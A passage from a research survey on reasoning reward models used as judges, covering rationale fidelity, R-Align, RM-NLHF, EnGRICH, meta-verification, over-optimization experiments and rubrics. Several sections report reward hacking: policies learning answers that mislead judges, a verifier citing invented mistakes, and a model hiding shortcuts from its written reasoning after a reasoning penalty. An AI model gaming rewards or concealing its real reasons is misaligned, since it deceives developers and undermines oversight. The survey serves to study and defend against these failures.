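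The bad reasons were probably a symptom rather than the cause of the collapse, since the policy receives only +1 or −1, not the reasons. If RRM often based its verdicts on superficial features, they would be right on benchmark pairs where those features happened to favor the better answer, and wrong once the policy learned to exploit them. The two judges also differ in size, starting model and training, so the comparison can't show that spurious correctness caused the collapse.

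Lai and colleagues support their case with correlations between each judge's scores and the average performance of the policies trained with it. On HelpSteer3, the correlation was 0.95 for the fidelity score and 0.37 for accuracy. These figures appear to rest on only seven judges: RRM and six versions of Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B. Most of the gap between the two correlations comes from RRM. Without it, the published averages give about 0.90 for the fidelity score and 0.81 for accuracy. Among the six similar judges, then, sound reasons still predict policy quality a little better than accuracy does, but accuracy also predicts it well.

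### Who wrote the reference reasons?

The fidelity score also depends heavily on Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference reasons and decided whether each judge's rationale agreed with them. For HelpSteer3, Gemini combined comments from several human reviewers, so the substance of the reasons came from people. For the other two datasets, Gemini was told which answer had won but not why, and had to produce the reasons itself. If it found no important difference, it was instructed to justify the label with minor ones, such as tone or formatting.

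On PPE, Gemini's own verdicts matched the human labels only 62.7% of the time, so for more than a third of those pairs it wrote the reference reasons for an answer it would not have chosen. Gemini also had the lowest spurious correctness of any model tested, at 1.6% on PPE, but its rationales there were compared with reference reasons it had written itself. People reviewed 53 of Qwen3-14B's rationales on HelpSteer3 and largely agreed with Gemini's decisions (an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). This supports using Gemini as a grader on HelpSteer3, where humans wrote the reference reasons, but doesn't test the reasons Gemini wrote for the other datasets.

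The paper's training method, also called R-Align, gives a judge a reward of 1 only if its verdict is right and its rationale agrees with the reference. A cheaper open model, GPT-OSS-120B, does the grading during training. At 14B, outcome-only training raised accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but it also raised spurious correctness from 40.0% to 46.9%. R-Align reached 76.3% accuracy and lowered spurious correctness to 29.2%. Outcome-only training doesn't always raise spurious correctness, since at 8B it caused hardly any change.

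R-Align's judges also trained better policies than judges trained only on outcomes. The starting policy averaged 53.9 across eight benchmarks. With the 14B judges, the average rose to 59.4 using the outcome-only judge and 61.7 using the R-Align judge. With the 8B judges, the averages were 57.6 and 59.7. However, the policy trained with the 8B R-Align judge got worse at following precise instructions, scoring 26.9 on a test of that skill, down from 32.0 before training.

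### Making a few human critiques go further

People rarely write down why they prefer an answer, and paying them to do so is expensive. Wang and colleagues first looked for a way to grade critiques automatically, using 49 that they had labeled by hand. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether a critique was correct, it agreed with their labels 73% of the time. When it instead compared the critique's main points with those of a human critique, agreement rose to 92%. For the cheaper GPT-5 mini, agreement rose from 49% to 86%. The sample is small, but the results suggest that even a strong model has trouble recognizing a sound reason without a human one to compare it with.

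Their method, RM-NLHF, gives a judge the reward

R = 0 for a wrong verdict, or 1 + λ × R_process for a right one

R_process is 1 if the judge's main points agree well enough with the human critique, and λ sets its weight. The training data contained about 36,000 pairs with human critiques and 128,000 without. For the pairs without human critiques, the team trained a "MetaRM", which reads the request, the answers and the judge's critique and predicts the reward that a comparison with a human critique would have given. The judge's writing changed during training, so the team kept training the MetaRM on the judge's new critiques of the pairs that had human critiques. Without these updates, its predictions got worse over time.

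The MetaRM is a scalar model, so it scores the judge's reasons without explaining the score. The judge could also exploit the reward for critiques. When an early version of the reward favored covering more of the human points, the judge learned to write as many criticisms as possible. Later, it kept repeating the same criticism, and the researchers had to tell the grading model to check for repetition.

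*EnGRICH* keeps more of the content of the human critiques. One model, the rubric generator, learns from 12,000 of them to list the key points that a good critique of a given pair should cover. A second model marks each key point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. If m, u and e are the numbers of points with each mark, the critique's score is

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

With three points matched, one missing and one incorrect, q = 6 / (6 + 1 + 2) = 0.67. If the judge had left out the incorrect point, it would count as missing and q would be 6 / (6 + 2) = 0.75, so a false reason lowers q more than a missing one. As in RM-NLHF, the judge gets the extra reward only when its verdict is right.

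EnGRICH also uses the key points when all of the judge's attempts at a pair end in the wrong verdict. Those attempts all earn the same reward, so GRPO gets no training signal from them. EnGRICH then shows the judge which points one of its critiques missed or got wrong, without revealing the right answer, and has it try again. If the new verdict is right, it replaces the old one, and the difference in rewards provides a training signal.

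Another 48,000 pairs have labels but no human critiques. The rubric generator writes key points for these too, and earns a reward if critiques with right verdicts score higher on them than critiques with wrong ones. This extends human criteria to new material, but the new signal is again only the label. Key points that separate right from wrong verdicts for a superficial reason would also earn the reward. The continued training on human critiques should limit this problem but can't rule it out.

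The extension improved accuracy. With a Gemma 3 12B judge, the full method averaged 70.3% across seven benchmarks, compared with 67.4% for outcome-only training. Rewarding reasons only on the pairs with human critiques also averaged 67.4%. Wang and colleagues similarly found that rewarding reasons on some pairs but not others did worse than rewarding only verdicts on every pair.

### Checking whether an alleged fault exists

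Mathematical proofs offer another way to check a rationale, because a reader can look for the alleged mistake in the proof itself. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier that lists the faults in a proof and then gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, its reward depended on the format and on how close its score was to an expert's:

R_score = 1 − |predicted score − expert score|

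This left a loophole. If a proof deserved 0.5 because of a small gap in step 3, the verifier could report a nonexistent mistake in step 7, give the proof 0.5 and still receive the full reward.

To close it, experts graded some of the verifier's analyses, and the team used these grades to train a meta-verifier. The meta-verifier checks whether the alleged faults exist and whether they justify the score. Its grade became a third factor in the reward:

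R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

Now the invented mistake in step 7 can reduce the whole reward to 0. On held-out proofs, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier measured this improvement after the verifier had been trained to satisfy it, so some of the increase may reflect the meta-verifier's biases. Shao and colleagues say that meta-verification improves the verifier's "faithfulness", but in this report's terms it improves soundness.

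The meta-verifier also helped label new proofs. The verifier analyzed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked any faults it reported. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score passed this check, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a genuine fault, the proof received a score of 1. Unclear cases went to experts or were thrown out. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labeling entirely.

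The proof-writing model trained with this verifier scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, an exam for university students on which the best human score was 90. A generative judge can therefore help train a very strong model when someone can check its reasons. The result doesn't show how much meta-verification contributed, because the system also used a lot of computing power to write, check and revise proofs.

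### How much do better reasons help the verdict?

The table compares judges trained with and without a reward for their reasons. The methods use different benchmarks, so only the two numbers within a row are comparable.

| Method | Standard for the reasons | Judge | Accuracy, verdict only | Accuracy, reasons and verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* | Human points | Qwen3 30B | 80.3% | 84.6% |
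| R-Align | References from Gemini | Qwen3-14B | 76.4% | 78.0% |
| RM-NLHF | Human critiques and a MetaRM | Qwen 7B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 61.6% | 63.4% |
| EnGRICH | Key points learned from human critiques | Gemma 3 12B | 67.4% | 70.3% |

All four gains are modest, and each was reported by the team that designed the method. The table includes all seven benchmarks, while RM-NLHF's published average of 64.8% leaves one out. The one direct comparison is less favorable to the earlier methods. When the EnGRICH team retrained RM-NLHF on its own data, the method was about level with outcome-only training, at 66.3% against 65.9% for one judge and 67.2% against 67.4% for another. The method from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* did slightly worse than outcome-only training for both judges, though it could use only the fifth of the data that had human critiques. EnGRICH scored highest for both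 judges, which is expected because the comparison comes from its own paper.

The effects on policies look more consistent. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* reports that a policy's creative writing score rose from 62% to 69% when its judge was trained on reasons as well as verdicts. On difficult general requests, the rise from 19% to 21% was within the margin of error. In head-to-head comparisons graded by language models, the policy trained with RM-NLHF's judge won 52% of the time and the one trained with an outcome-only judge won 39%. Training with EnGRICH raised a policy's score on a test of precise instructions from 84.8% to 87.1%, while training with an outcome-only judge lowered it to 83.7%.

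### Good reasons need not be the real ones

All of these methods reward reasons that agree with a reference or survive a check. That trains soundness, which doesn't guarantee faithfulness. Suppose the earlier judge, which picks the sympathetic answer because of its bulleted list, writes eight rationales that all end in the right verdict. Four mention the list and four mention empathy. Outcome-only training gives all eight the same reward, so with GRPO the judge learns nothing from them. If the reference mentions empathy, a reward for reasons gives the four rationales that mention empathy an advantage of +1 and the other four −1. Since the verdicts are identical, this rewards only a difference in the text.

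The judge could respond by paying more attention to empathy, or it could keep choosing the bulleted list and learn to write about empathy. Both would earn the same reward on this pair. In the second case, training has replaced a bad but accurate reason with a good one that had nothing to do with the verdict, so a developer reading it would no longer see evidence of the problem.

There is some evidence that more than the wording changes. A policy trained by one of these judges receives only the verdict, so if a new judge produces a better policy, its verdicts must have changed too. But better verdicts and better reasons can still be separate achievements. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* also tried adding the two rewards instead of multiplying them:

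R = 0.8 × R_rationale + 0.2 × R_outcome

With this formula, a judge can earn 0.8 for perfect reasons followed by the wrong verdict. The judge trained this way had an average accuracy of 85.5%, slightly higher than the 84.6% of the multiplied version. But its rationale contradicted its verdict in 16.5% of cases, compared with 0.9% for the multiplied version. In those cases, something other than the stated reasons must have settled the verdict. Multiplying the rewards nearly eliminated these contradictions, but agreement between the reasons and the verdict doesn't show that the reasons produced it.

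Training can make a model's written reasoning less open. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, so anyone reading the reasoning might have thought the penalty was working. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

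This model was a policy, not a judge, and the penalty discouraged it from mentioning shortcuts, whereas R-Align and similar methods encourage judges to give good reasons. But rewarding good reasons also discourages judges from admitting shortcuts. If a judge admits to choosing an answer for its bullet points, length or date, that reason will rarely match a human reference, so the judge gets a lower reward than one that gives a respectable reason for the same choice.

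Cue tests before and after training could show which of these happens. If false dates change fewer of a judge's verdicts after training that rewards good reasons, the judge has improved. If the dates change just as many verdicts but the judge mentions them less often, training has only made its rationales more convincing.

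## Does a reasoning judge hold up when a policy is trained against it?

Most of the tests described so far give a judge a fixed set of answers. In training, the answers change in response to the judge, so the policy in effect searches for answers the judge overrates. Even if a judge overrates only one kind of answer in a thousand, the policy may learn to produce that kind every time.

This leads to over-optimization, in which the training judge's score keeps rising while independently measured quality falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes it as an extreme form of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target.

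### A model in place of people

Measuring over-optimization with human judges is expensive because they have to keep rating answers throughout training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced them with a large scalar reward model, the "gold" model, which labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller scalar models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from these labels and supplied the rewards. The gold model then scored the resulting answers. Because it had provided the labels, its scores counted as the truth, and any gap between the two scores was the smaller model's error.

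The gold score first rose and then fell. For Best-of-N, it followed the formula

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the answers have moved from what the policy originally produced. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and falls to 0.8 at d = 4. For reinforcement learning, the formula replaces the second d with log d.

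Larger reward models and more training data raised gold scores. A penalty on KL divergence acted only like early stopping. It did not raise the gold score reached at a given KL divergence from the initial policy.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, ran a similar experiment with two small policies trained on grade-school math problems, but measured them against the correct answers rather than against another model. The judges gave the probability of "Yes" without writing a rationale, and they didn't see the correct answers. Across 12 combinations of judge and policy, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points, although the judges accepted more and more answers. In a control that used correct answers as the reward, the larger policy gained about 5 points and the smaller one showed no clear gain, so the judges were only part of the reason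 for the limited improvement.

Better judges accepted fewer wrong answers. A judge with 1.5 billion parameters initially accepted 45% of the smaller policy's wrong answers, at a cutoff that accepted 80% of the right ones. Late in training, it accepted 99% of the wrong answers, and the policy's accuracy had fallen from 33% to 9%. A 7B judge went from accepting 16% of wrong answers to 47%, and the policy's accuracy ended where it began. One wrong answer that the 7B judge accepted correctly works out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gives the total as 31. A judge that wrote out the addition would have had a good chance of catching this error.

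### Reasoning judges in training

Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale (not the DeepSeek-GRM team) tested whether a reasoning judge holds up when a policy is trained against it on requests that have no correct answer to check. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) followed Gao's design, with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge. The model reasoned at length about each answer and scored it from 0 to 9, providing about 164,000 labels for training smaller judges built on Qwen3.

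Judges without reasoning, at 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B parameters, learned to output the score directly. Reasoning judges, at 1.7B, 4B and 8B, first learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning as well as its scores. They then had reinforcement learning with the reward

r = 1 − (judge's score − reference score)² / 81

or −1 if the output contained no valid score. A judge that gives 5 when the reference gives 7 earns 1 − 4/81 = 0.95. This second stage mainly fixed formatting. Before it, 5% to 10% of the outputs were unusable, for example because the judge repeated itself or never stopped.

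On new answers from the same source, judges with and without reasoning agreed with the reference judge similarly well. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the 14B judge without reasoning scored 87.8, between the reasoning judges at 4B (85.9) and 8B (89.3). A developer choosing between the 14B judge and the 4B reasoning judge on this evidence would probably have chosen the 14B one, which was slightly more accurate and didn't have to write a rationale.

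Liu and colleagues then used the judges to train three policies: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. They trained with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, using the judge's expected score as the reward. At intervals, the training judge and the reference judge scored the policy's answers to 1,000 new requests.

All the judges without reasoning failed. Most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, but their scores from the reference judge rose for a while and then dropped badly. Larger judges delayed the drop and allowed a higher peak. A KL penalty didn't prevent the drop at any of the four strengths the researchers tried with the 14B judge and the Llama policy, which agrees with Gao's finding.

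When policies were trained against the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, their scores from the reference judge kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Policies trained against the 1.7B reasoning judge peaked higher than those trained against the 1.7B judge without reasoning, but their scores also declined afterward.

### What the high scores meant

These results are weaker evidence for reasoning judges than they look, because the policies had learned to write answers that mislead judges. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 examples from the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found the same strategy in all of them. The reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, already had instructions to look for answers crafted to get a high score and to treat them as very poor. The researchers changed the instructions several times, eventually targeting this strategy, but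 the judge still didn't detect it.

The strategy also worked on a judge that had played no part in training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a benchmark in which a language model, here GPT-4.1, compares each answer with one from a fixed opponent. The Llama policy, a small model, scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3, which scored 92.4%. On harder, mostly technical requests, it scored 39.1%. A 70B model from the same Llama generation scored 36.4% on creative writing and 8.2% on the harder requests.

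The strength of the effect varied by policy. The two Qwen policies did not reach the same level on Arena-Hard, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the starting model explains the difference. GPT-4.1 comes from the same company as gpt-oss-120b, so the two may share weaknesses that another developer's judge would not have. Both judges date from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to mislead.

The researchers repeated the experiment with pairwise judges. For each request, the policy wrote a group of answers, and each answer's reward was the share of the others that it beat. Comparing every pair of answers made training take about six times as long, so they tried only 8B judges and the Llama policy. The judge without reasoning agreed with the reference judge's choices 90.0% of the time, and the reasoning judge agreed 94.8% of the time. As before, the reference judge's scores fell for the policy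 trained against the judge without reasoning and rose for the policy trained against the reasoning judge. That policy had again learned to write misleading answers. It scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder requests, almost level with o3 on both. Without the benchmark's correction for style, it scored 99.2% and 97.2%.

### Why the reference judge was fooled too

Liu and colleagues changed one part of the recipe at a time to find out why the reference judge had given the high scores.

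| Judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Reference judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the reference judge | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned only by reinforcement learning | 85.1 | Showed similar over-optimization |
| 8B, reasoning learned only by reinforcement learning | 86.0 | Showed similar over-optimization |
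| 8B, imitating short reasoning (about 43 tokens) | 79.9 | Showed more over-optimization than with medium reasoning |
| 8B, imitating medium reasoning (about 200 tokens) | 86.0 | Stronger than with short reasoning, weaker than with long |
| 4B, imitating long reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, imitating long reasoning (about 980 tokens) | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Agreement on existing answers doesn't explain the pattern. The 4B judge that imitated long reasoning and the 8B judge that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone had nearly the same agreement (85.9 and 86.0), but the policies trained against them turned out very differently. The judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, yet its policies still did badly. The earlier comparison of RRM and Qwen3-14B showed the same mismatch.

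Reasoning before scoring wasn't enough to prevent exploitation either. The judges trained only by reinforcement learning reasoned first, yet policies exploited them much as they exploited judges that didn't reason. When an ordinary Qwen3 4B model served as a reasoning judge without any of this training, it quickly gave its policies higher scores, but their scores from the reference judge improved little.

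The most likely explanation is that the smaller judges learned the reference judge's mistakes when they were trained to imitate its reasoning. A policy that learns to produce answers these judges overrate will then often produce answers that the reference judge overrates too. The judges trained without imitation had weaknesses that the reference judge didn't share, so its scores could reveal when a policy exploited them. If this explanation is right, policies exploited the 4B and 8B judges with long reasoning like the rest, but the experiment's own measure of quality could not detect it.

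*RubricBench* (2026) takes the common view that dividing quality into checkable criteria limits reward hacking, and argues that generative judges without explicit constraints often invent critiques to justify biased verdicts. The experiment by Liu and colleagues also tests this view, because the reference judge wrote a list of criteria for every request and the 14B judge read it before scoring. The criteria raised an untrained 14B judge's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9, but the policies still exploited the trained version. This doesn't settle whether rubrics limit reward hacking, because the judge still gave a single overall score, whereas the criteria in *RubricBench* are separate yes-or-no checks, which leave the judge less freedom.

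### Agreement between judges and convincing mistakes

Two judges may both give an answer a 9 because it is good or because it fools them. Agreement is better evidence of quality when the judges were trained separately, but GPT-4.1's verdicts show that even then it doesn't guarantee quality. The problem affects much of the evidence about reward models, since researchers often use one language model to train a policy and another to grade it. In the previous section, for example, language models graded the head-to-head comparisons that favored the policy trained with RM-NLHF's judge. Tests with checkable answers are safer. In the R-Align experiment, such tests helped reveal that a policy was getting worse while its reward from RRM, a reasoning judge, kept rising.

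Liu and colleagues also print the reasoning of the reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, about one misleading answer. The user had asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful, and the policy didn't write them. In its reasoning, the judge labeled the response correct and free of adversarial content, then scored it 9. The score follows from the reasoning, but the reasoning depends on a false premise that the judge took from the answer itself.

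In this report's terms, the rationale is unsound but may well be faithful, because the mistaken premise probably did produce the score. A cue test might not detect the error, and neither would a check that the reasons support the score, because they do. A person would see the error within seconds if they read the rationale next to the user's request, but might miss it if they read only the rationale.

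### Do written critiques make training more stable?

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion for image generators in *RationalRewards*. They trained an 8B reward model that writes a critique of an image before scoring it. The model gives a justification and a score from 1 to 4 for each of up to four criteria: how well the image follows the instruction, how well an edited image preserves the original, physical and visual quality, and text rendering. The reward is the average of the scores that apply.

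The RationalRewards paper argues that a reasoning judge resists reward hacking because it has to produce coherent reasons before the score, and a high score is hard to justify if the image contains no evidence of quality. In the paper's examples, an image generator trained on a scalar reward produces visibly worse images as its reward rises. With RationalRewards, image quality holds up, and the reward on new requests rises together with benchmark scores.

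The comparison also includes a general vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, which can write critiques but had no training on human preferences. The first three rows below cover image creation, and the last two cover image editing, which uses a different benchmark with a much smaller scale.

| Generator | Before training | Scalar reward | Qwen3-VL-32B as judge | RationalRewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
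| FLUX.1-dev | 61.0 | 60.1 | 66.5 | 70.3 |
| SD-3.5-Medium | 60.7 | 62.6 | 66.7 | 70.6 |
| Qwen-Image | 78.4 | 75.6 | 80.2 | 82.6 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext (editing) | 3.52 | 3.66 | 3.67 | 3.84 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit (editing) | 4.27 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 4.38 |

RationalRewards produced the best generator in every row, so it was clearly a more useful reward than these scalar models. It's less clear that the critiques were the reason. In editing, the general judge did no better than the scalar reward, so being able to write critiques was not enough to improve the generator further. RationalRewards also differs from the scalar models in its starting model, training data and use of a much larger teacher model. A fair test would train a scalar model from the same 8B starting point on the same preferences, as RRM did with DirectJudge, and then train a generator against each reward model.

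The scores for individual skills are less uniform. SD-3.5-Medium's text-rendering score fell from 15.2 to 10.1 when the model was trained with RationalRewards, but rose to 21.8 with the scalar reward. Text rendering is one of the four criteria that RationalRewards judges, so a generator can get worse at something the critiques explicitly cover while its overall score improves. The generator is trained only on the average of the four scores, so a gain on one criterion can offset a loss on another.

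The critiques should be read with some caution. To create training examples, Wang and colleagues told the larger model which of two images people had preferred and had it write a rationale. They then gave the same model the request and the rationale, without the images, and kept the rationale only if the model could tell from it which image had won. About 72% passed. This is a form of the earlier test of scoring from the rationale alone, but it was easy to pass because the rationale already included a score and a winner for each criterion. For critiques of single images, the larger model received the comparison as a hint and was told not to mention it and to write as if the judgment were its own, so the judge learned to reason from text that hid the source of its conclusions.

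The results from Liu and colleagues also count against the proposed explanation. Their judges trained only by reinforcement learning had to reason before scoring and were exploited anyway, and gpt-oss-120b wrote a coherent justification for a worthless answer. Images may be harder to exploit than text. But the late jump in the language experiment suggests that some weaknesses appear only after long training, and the image runs were much shorter. The RationalRewards paper gives 384 GPU-hours in one place and 16 in another, while each language policy took about 3,840, not counting the hardware for the judges. The paper's training curves, selected images and benchmark scores show that training stayed stable for as long as it ran, but there are no human ratings of the trained generators' images.

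### Predicting which weakness a policy will find

Since accuracy on existing answers says so little about training, developers need another way to test a judge beforehand. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied judges that compare answers to math problems with a known solution. They argue that two things matter for each kind of worthless answer: how often the policy writes it and how often the judge accepts it. The product gives the number of undeserved rewards to expect:

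rewards per step = answers per step × share of that kind × share accepted

Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per step. If 2% of them are one kind of worthless answer and the judge accepts 60% of those, the policy gets about 3 undeserved rewards per step. If another 0.3% are a second kind and the judge accepts 95% of those, the policy gets about 0.7 more. The first kind is the greater danger, even though the judge accepts a larger share of the second.

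Policies exploited a weakness in 12 of the study's 36 main training runs, and in all 12 the weakness they exploited first had the highest product. The weakness that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6 of those runs. Policies exploited the more accurate of two related judges (97.9% against 93.3%) in all three of its runs on hard problems, and the less accurate one in only one of three. They exploited judges only on hard problems, where an undeserved reward is often the only reward in its group, so GRPO gives it a large advantage.

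The method has two limits. The researchers had to add the worthless answers to the policy's earlier training, because the original policy almost never wrote them, and they had to know what to look for. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the misleading answers became effective only after hundreds of training steps, so an audit of the starting policy would probably have missed them.

### What developers report

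Developers already use generative judges to train released models. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with a generative reward model that compares two answers, giving each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and the pair a ranking score from 1 to 6. The policy's outputs quickly grew longer during training. The report distinguishes this growth from reward hacking because most of the extra length was in the policy's reasoning, which the judge didn't read. NVIDIA added a bonus for shorter outputs within each group, and an extra brevity bonus only for answers that also scored well. The bonuses save computing power and keep the policy from writing short, poor answers, but they wouldn't stop a policy from misleading the judge.

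DeepSeek also trained DeepSeekMath-V2 against a generative verifier, with the meta-verifier described earlier as a safeguard. The meta-verifier is closer to the kind of check needed for misleading answers, because it compares the verifier's claims with the answer. But it checks for faults the verifier invented, while the policies in Liu and colleagues' experiment gained from undeserved praise.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) tries to make the judge more reliable before policy training begins. Several leading models score each answer on every criterion, and the median becomes the training label, so one model's error has less influence. The judge's reward depends only on fields that a program can check, such as the score for each criterion or a value copied from the answer. The judge's free-form reasoning is not directly supervised, so it can still give unsound reasons,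 as it can under outcome-only training.

*RubricArmor* (2026) lists further defenses for rubric-based rewards, including randomly dropping some criteria at each step so that the rubric varies. Its own method repairs faults in the rubrics before training. Liu and colleagues recommend training judges on misleading answers, updating their instructions as policies change and combining several judges. Combining judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Some answers fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, which suggests that developers should test whether their judges' mistakes differ. Developers should also have people read some of the highest-scoring answers during training, since that is how Liu and colleagues discovered what their policies had learned.

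## When a judge is given a rubric, does the rubric or the reasoning explain the score?

A rubric replaces the question "Is this a good answer?" with a list of narrower ones, such as whether the answer stays under a word limit. In item-level scoring, the judge gives a separate verdict on each criterion, and a program combines the verdicts into the reward. In the previous section's experiment, the judge that read a rubric gave only one overall score, and policies exploited it. Item-level scoring records more, but a reader still needs to know whether the criteria or the judge's reasoning explains the verdicts.

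### Who writes the rubric, and when

People can write the criteria in advance. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, and trained a judge to score answers by whichever principle a developer supplies. One principle favors clear, concise language without jargon.

A model can also write a new rubric for each prompt. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) includes typical instructions for this, which tell the model to read only the user's prompt, invent nothing about the answers, and write four to seven questions that a judge can check independently. Or the judge can write criteria inside its own reasoning, as RM-R1 does. By then it has read the answers, so it can choose criteria that favor the one it already prefers.

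| Who writes the rubric | What a reader can know before the score | What a reader learns only afterward |
|---|---|---|
| People, in advance | All the criteria and any weights | The verdict on each criterion and the stated reasons |
| A model, for each prompt | The criteria for that prompt, once the model has written them | The verdict on each criterion and the stated reasons |
| The judge, while reasoning | At most, general instructions for writing criteria | The criteria, the verdicts and the stated reasons |

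Some systems fall between these cases. In *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), a model writes several rubrics for a prompt and keeps the one that best separates a set of sample answers. It then adds criteria for flaws in those answers and removes weak criteria. A developer can still read the final rubric before training, but it reflects the mistakes that the sample answers happened to contain.

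### The same total from different items

Suppose a user asks for a short condolence note to a colleague, and two judges score the note with the same rubric. The criteria and verdicts in this example are invented.

| Criterion | Weight | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds sincere | 4 | Pass | Fail |
| Offers specific help | 3 | Fail | Pass |
| Doesn't tell the reader how to grieve | 2 | Fail | Pass |
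| Has at most 120 words | 1 | Pass | Fail |
| Total | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The reward is the weight of the passed criteria divided by the total weight, so both judges give 5/10 = 0.5 even though they disagree about every criterion.

Anyone can check this arithmetic or redo it with other weights. If a developer drops the sincerity criterion, Judge 1's reward falls to 1/6, or 0.17, and Judge 2's rises to 5/6, or 0.83, and neither judge has to run again. Counting the words would show which judge is wrong about the length, but no check that simple would settle whether the note sounds sincere. A neural network produces that judgment, just as it would produce a single overall score, so the rubric divides the learned judgment into smaller pieces without removing it.

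### Crossing rubrics with reasoning

Researchers could separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reasoning by training four judges from the same model and data. One would have neither a rubric nor reasoning, one only a rubric, one only reasoning, and one both. They would measure each judge's accuracy, its agreement with people on each criterion, and whether changing a criterion changes the score.

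*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this on accuracy. The NVIDIA team started with about 41,000 prompts, each with two answers and people's written comments on them. DeepSeek-V3 turned the comments into principles with yes-or-no verdicts and had to quote the passage that supported each verdict. For example, a complaint that some code needed comments became "includes inline comments: no". The team dropped partial verdicts and kept a principle only if every other person who reviewed the answer had raised a similar one. This left about 33,000 examples from 1.2 million extracted principles. Three volunteers checked 126 of the examples, and their majority view matched the extracted verdict 88.9% of the time.

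The team then trained two models to say whether an answer satisfies a given principle. The scalar model answers immediately, while the generative model reasons first. In both cases

reward = log P(Yes) − log P(No)

The table compares them with two models that receive no principle. PrincipleBench, the team's own benchmark, contains pairs of answers where people agreed that one satisfies a principle, such as avoiding repetition, and the other doesn't.

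| Accuracy (%) | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No principle, no reasoning (Bradley-Terry) | 78.5 | 68.9 | 89.5 |
| Principle, no reasoning | 83.6 | 76.3 | 91.6 |
| No principle, reasoning | 82.7 | 75.1 | 82.1 |
| Principle and reasoning | 86.2 | 81.4 | 83.8 |

Principles and reasoning both seem to help on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, and the model with both does best. On PrincipleBench, however, the reasoning models score more than 7 points lower. Wang and colleagues suspect that reasoning models focus on correctness because their earlier training rewarded it, and so neglect qualities such as clarity. The comparison is confounded because the two reasoning models were trained from different language models, and neither shares a starting model with the scalar model that reads principles.

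It's also unclear how much the stated principle contributes during scoring. The researchers chose a principle to suit each category of question. When they gave the scalar model the same principle, "accuracy of information", for every question, its RM-Bench score fell only from 83.6% to 81.9%. It kept 3.4 points of its 5.1-point lead over the Bradley-Terry model, and those points probably came from training. The choice of principle mattered more on JudgeBench, where the score fell from 76.3% to 70.9%.

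For JudgeBench's reasoning questions, the team used the principle "ethical compliance", and the generative model was right 85.7% of the time. Ethics can hardly distinguish right from wrong answers to such questions, so the model was probably judging general quality or correctness. If so, the principle in the prompt would mislead anyone who took it as the reason for the score.

PrincipleBench has a similar weakness. The Bradley-Terry model scored 89.5% without seeing the principles, while RewardAnything, which is built to follow principles, scored 73.5%. Apparently the answer that satisfies the principle is usually also better overall, so a judge can do well while ignoring the principle. RewardAnything's accuracy also depended on the order of the answers. On JudgeBench, it was right 77.1% of the time when the better answer came first and 65.1% when it came second.

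The method did produce a better policy. Training with the generative model raised Qwen3-32B's score on Arena-Hard v2 from 44.0 to 55.6, while training with the Bradley-Terry model raised it to only 47.5. A language model did the grading, though.

### A rubric that disappears before scoring

Criteria can improve a reward model even when they are not part of its input. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) had a language model list the qualities that should matter for a question, such as factuality, and then rewrite answers to make them better or worse in one of these respects. A scalar reward model then learned to prefer the better version.

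The researchers also paired answers with an unrelated question and labeled the pair a tie. Neither answer helps with the new question, so the reward model should learn to ignore remaining differences such as length. Together, these changes raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%.

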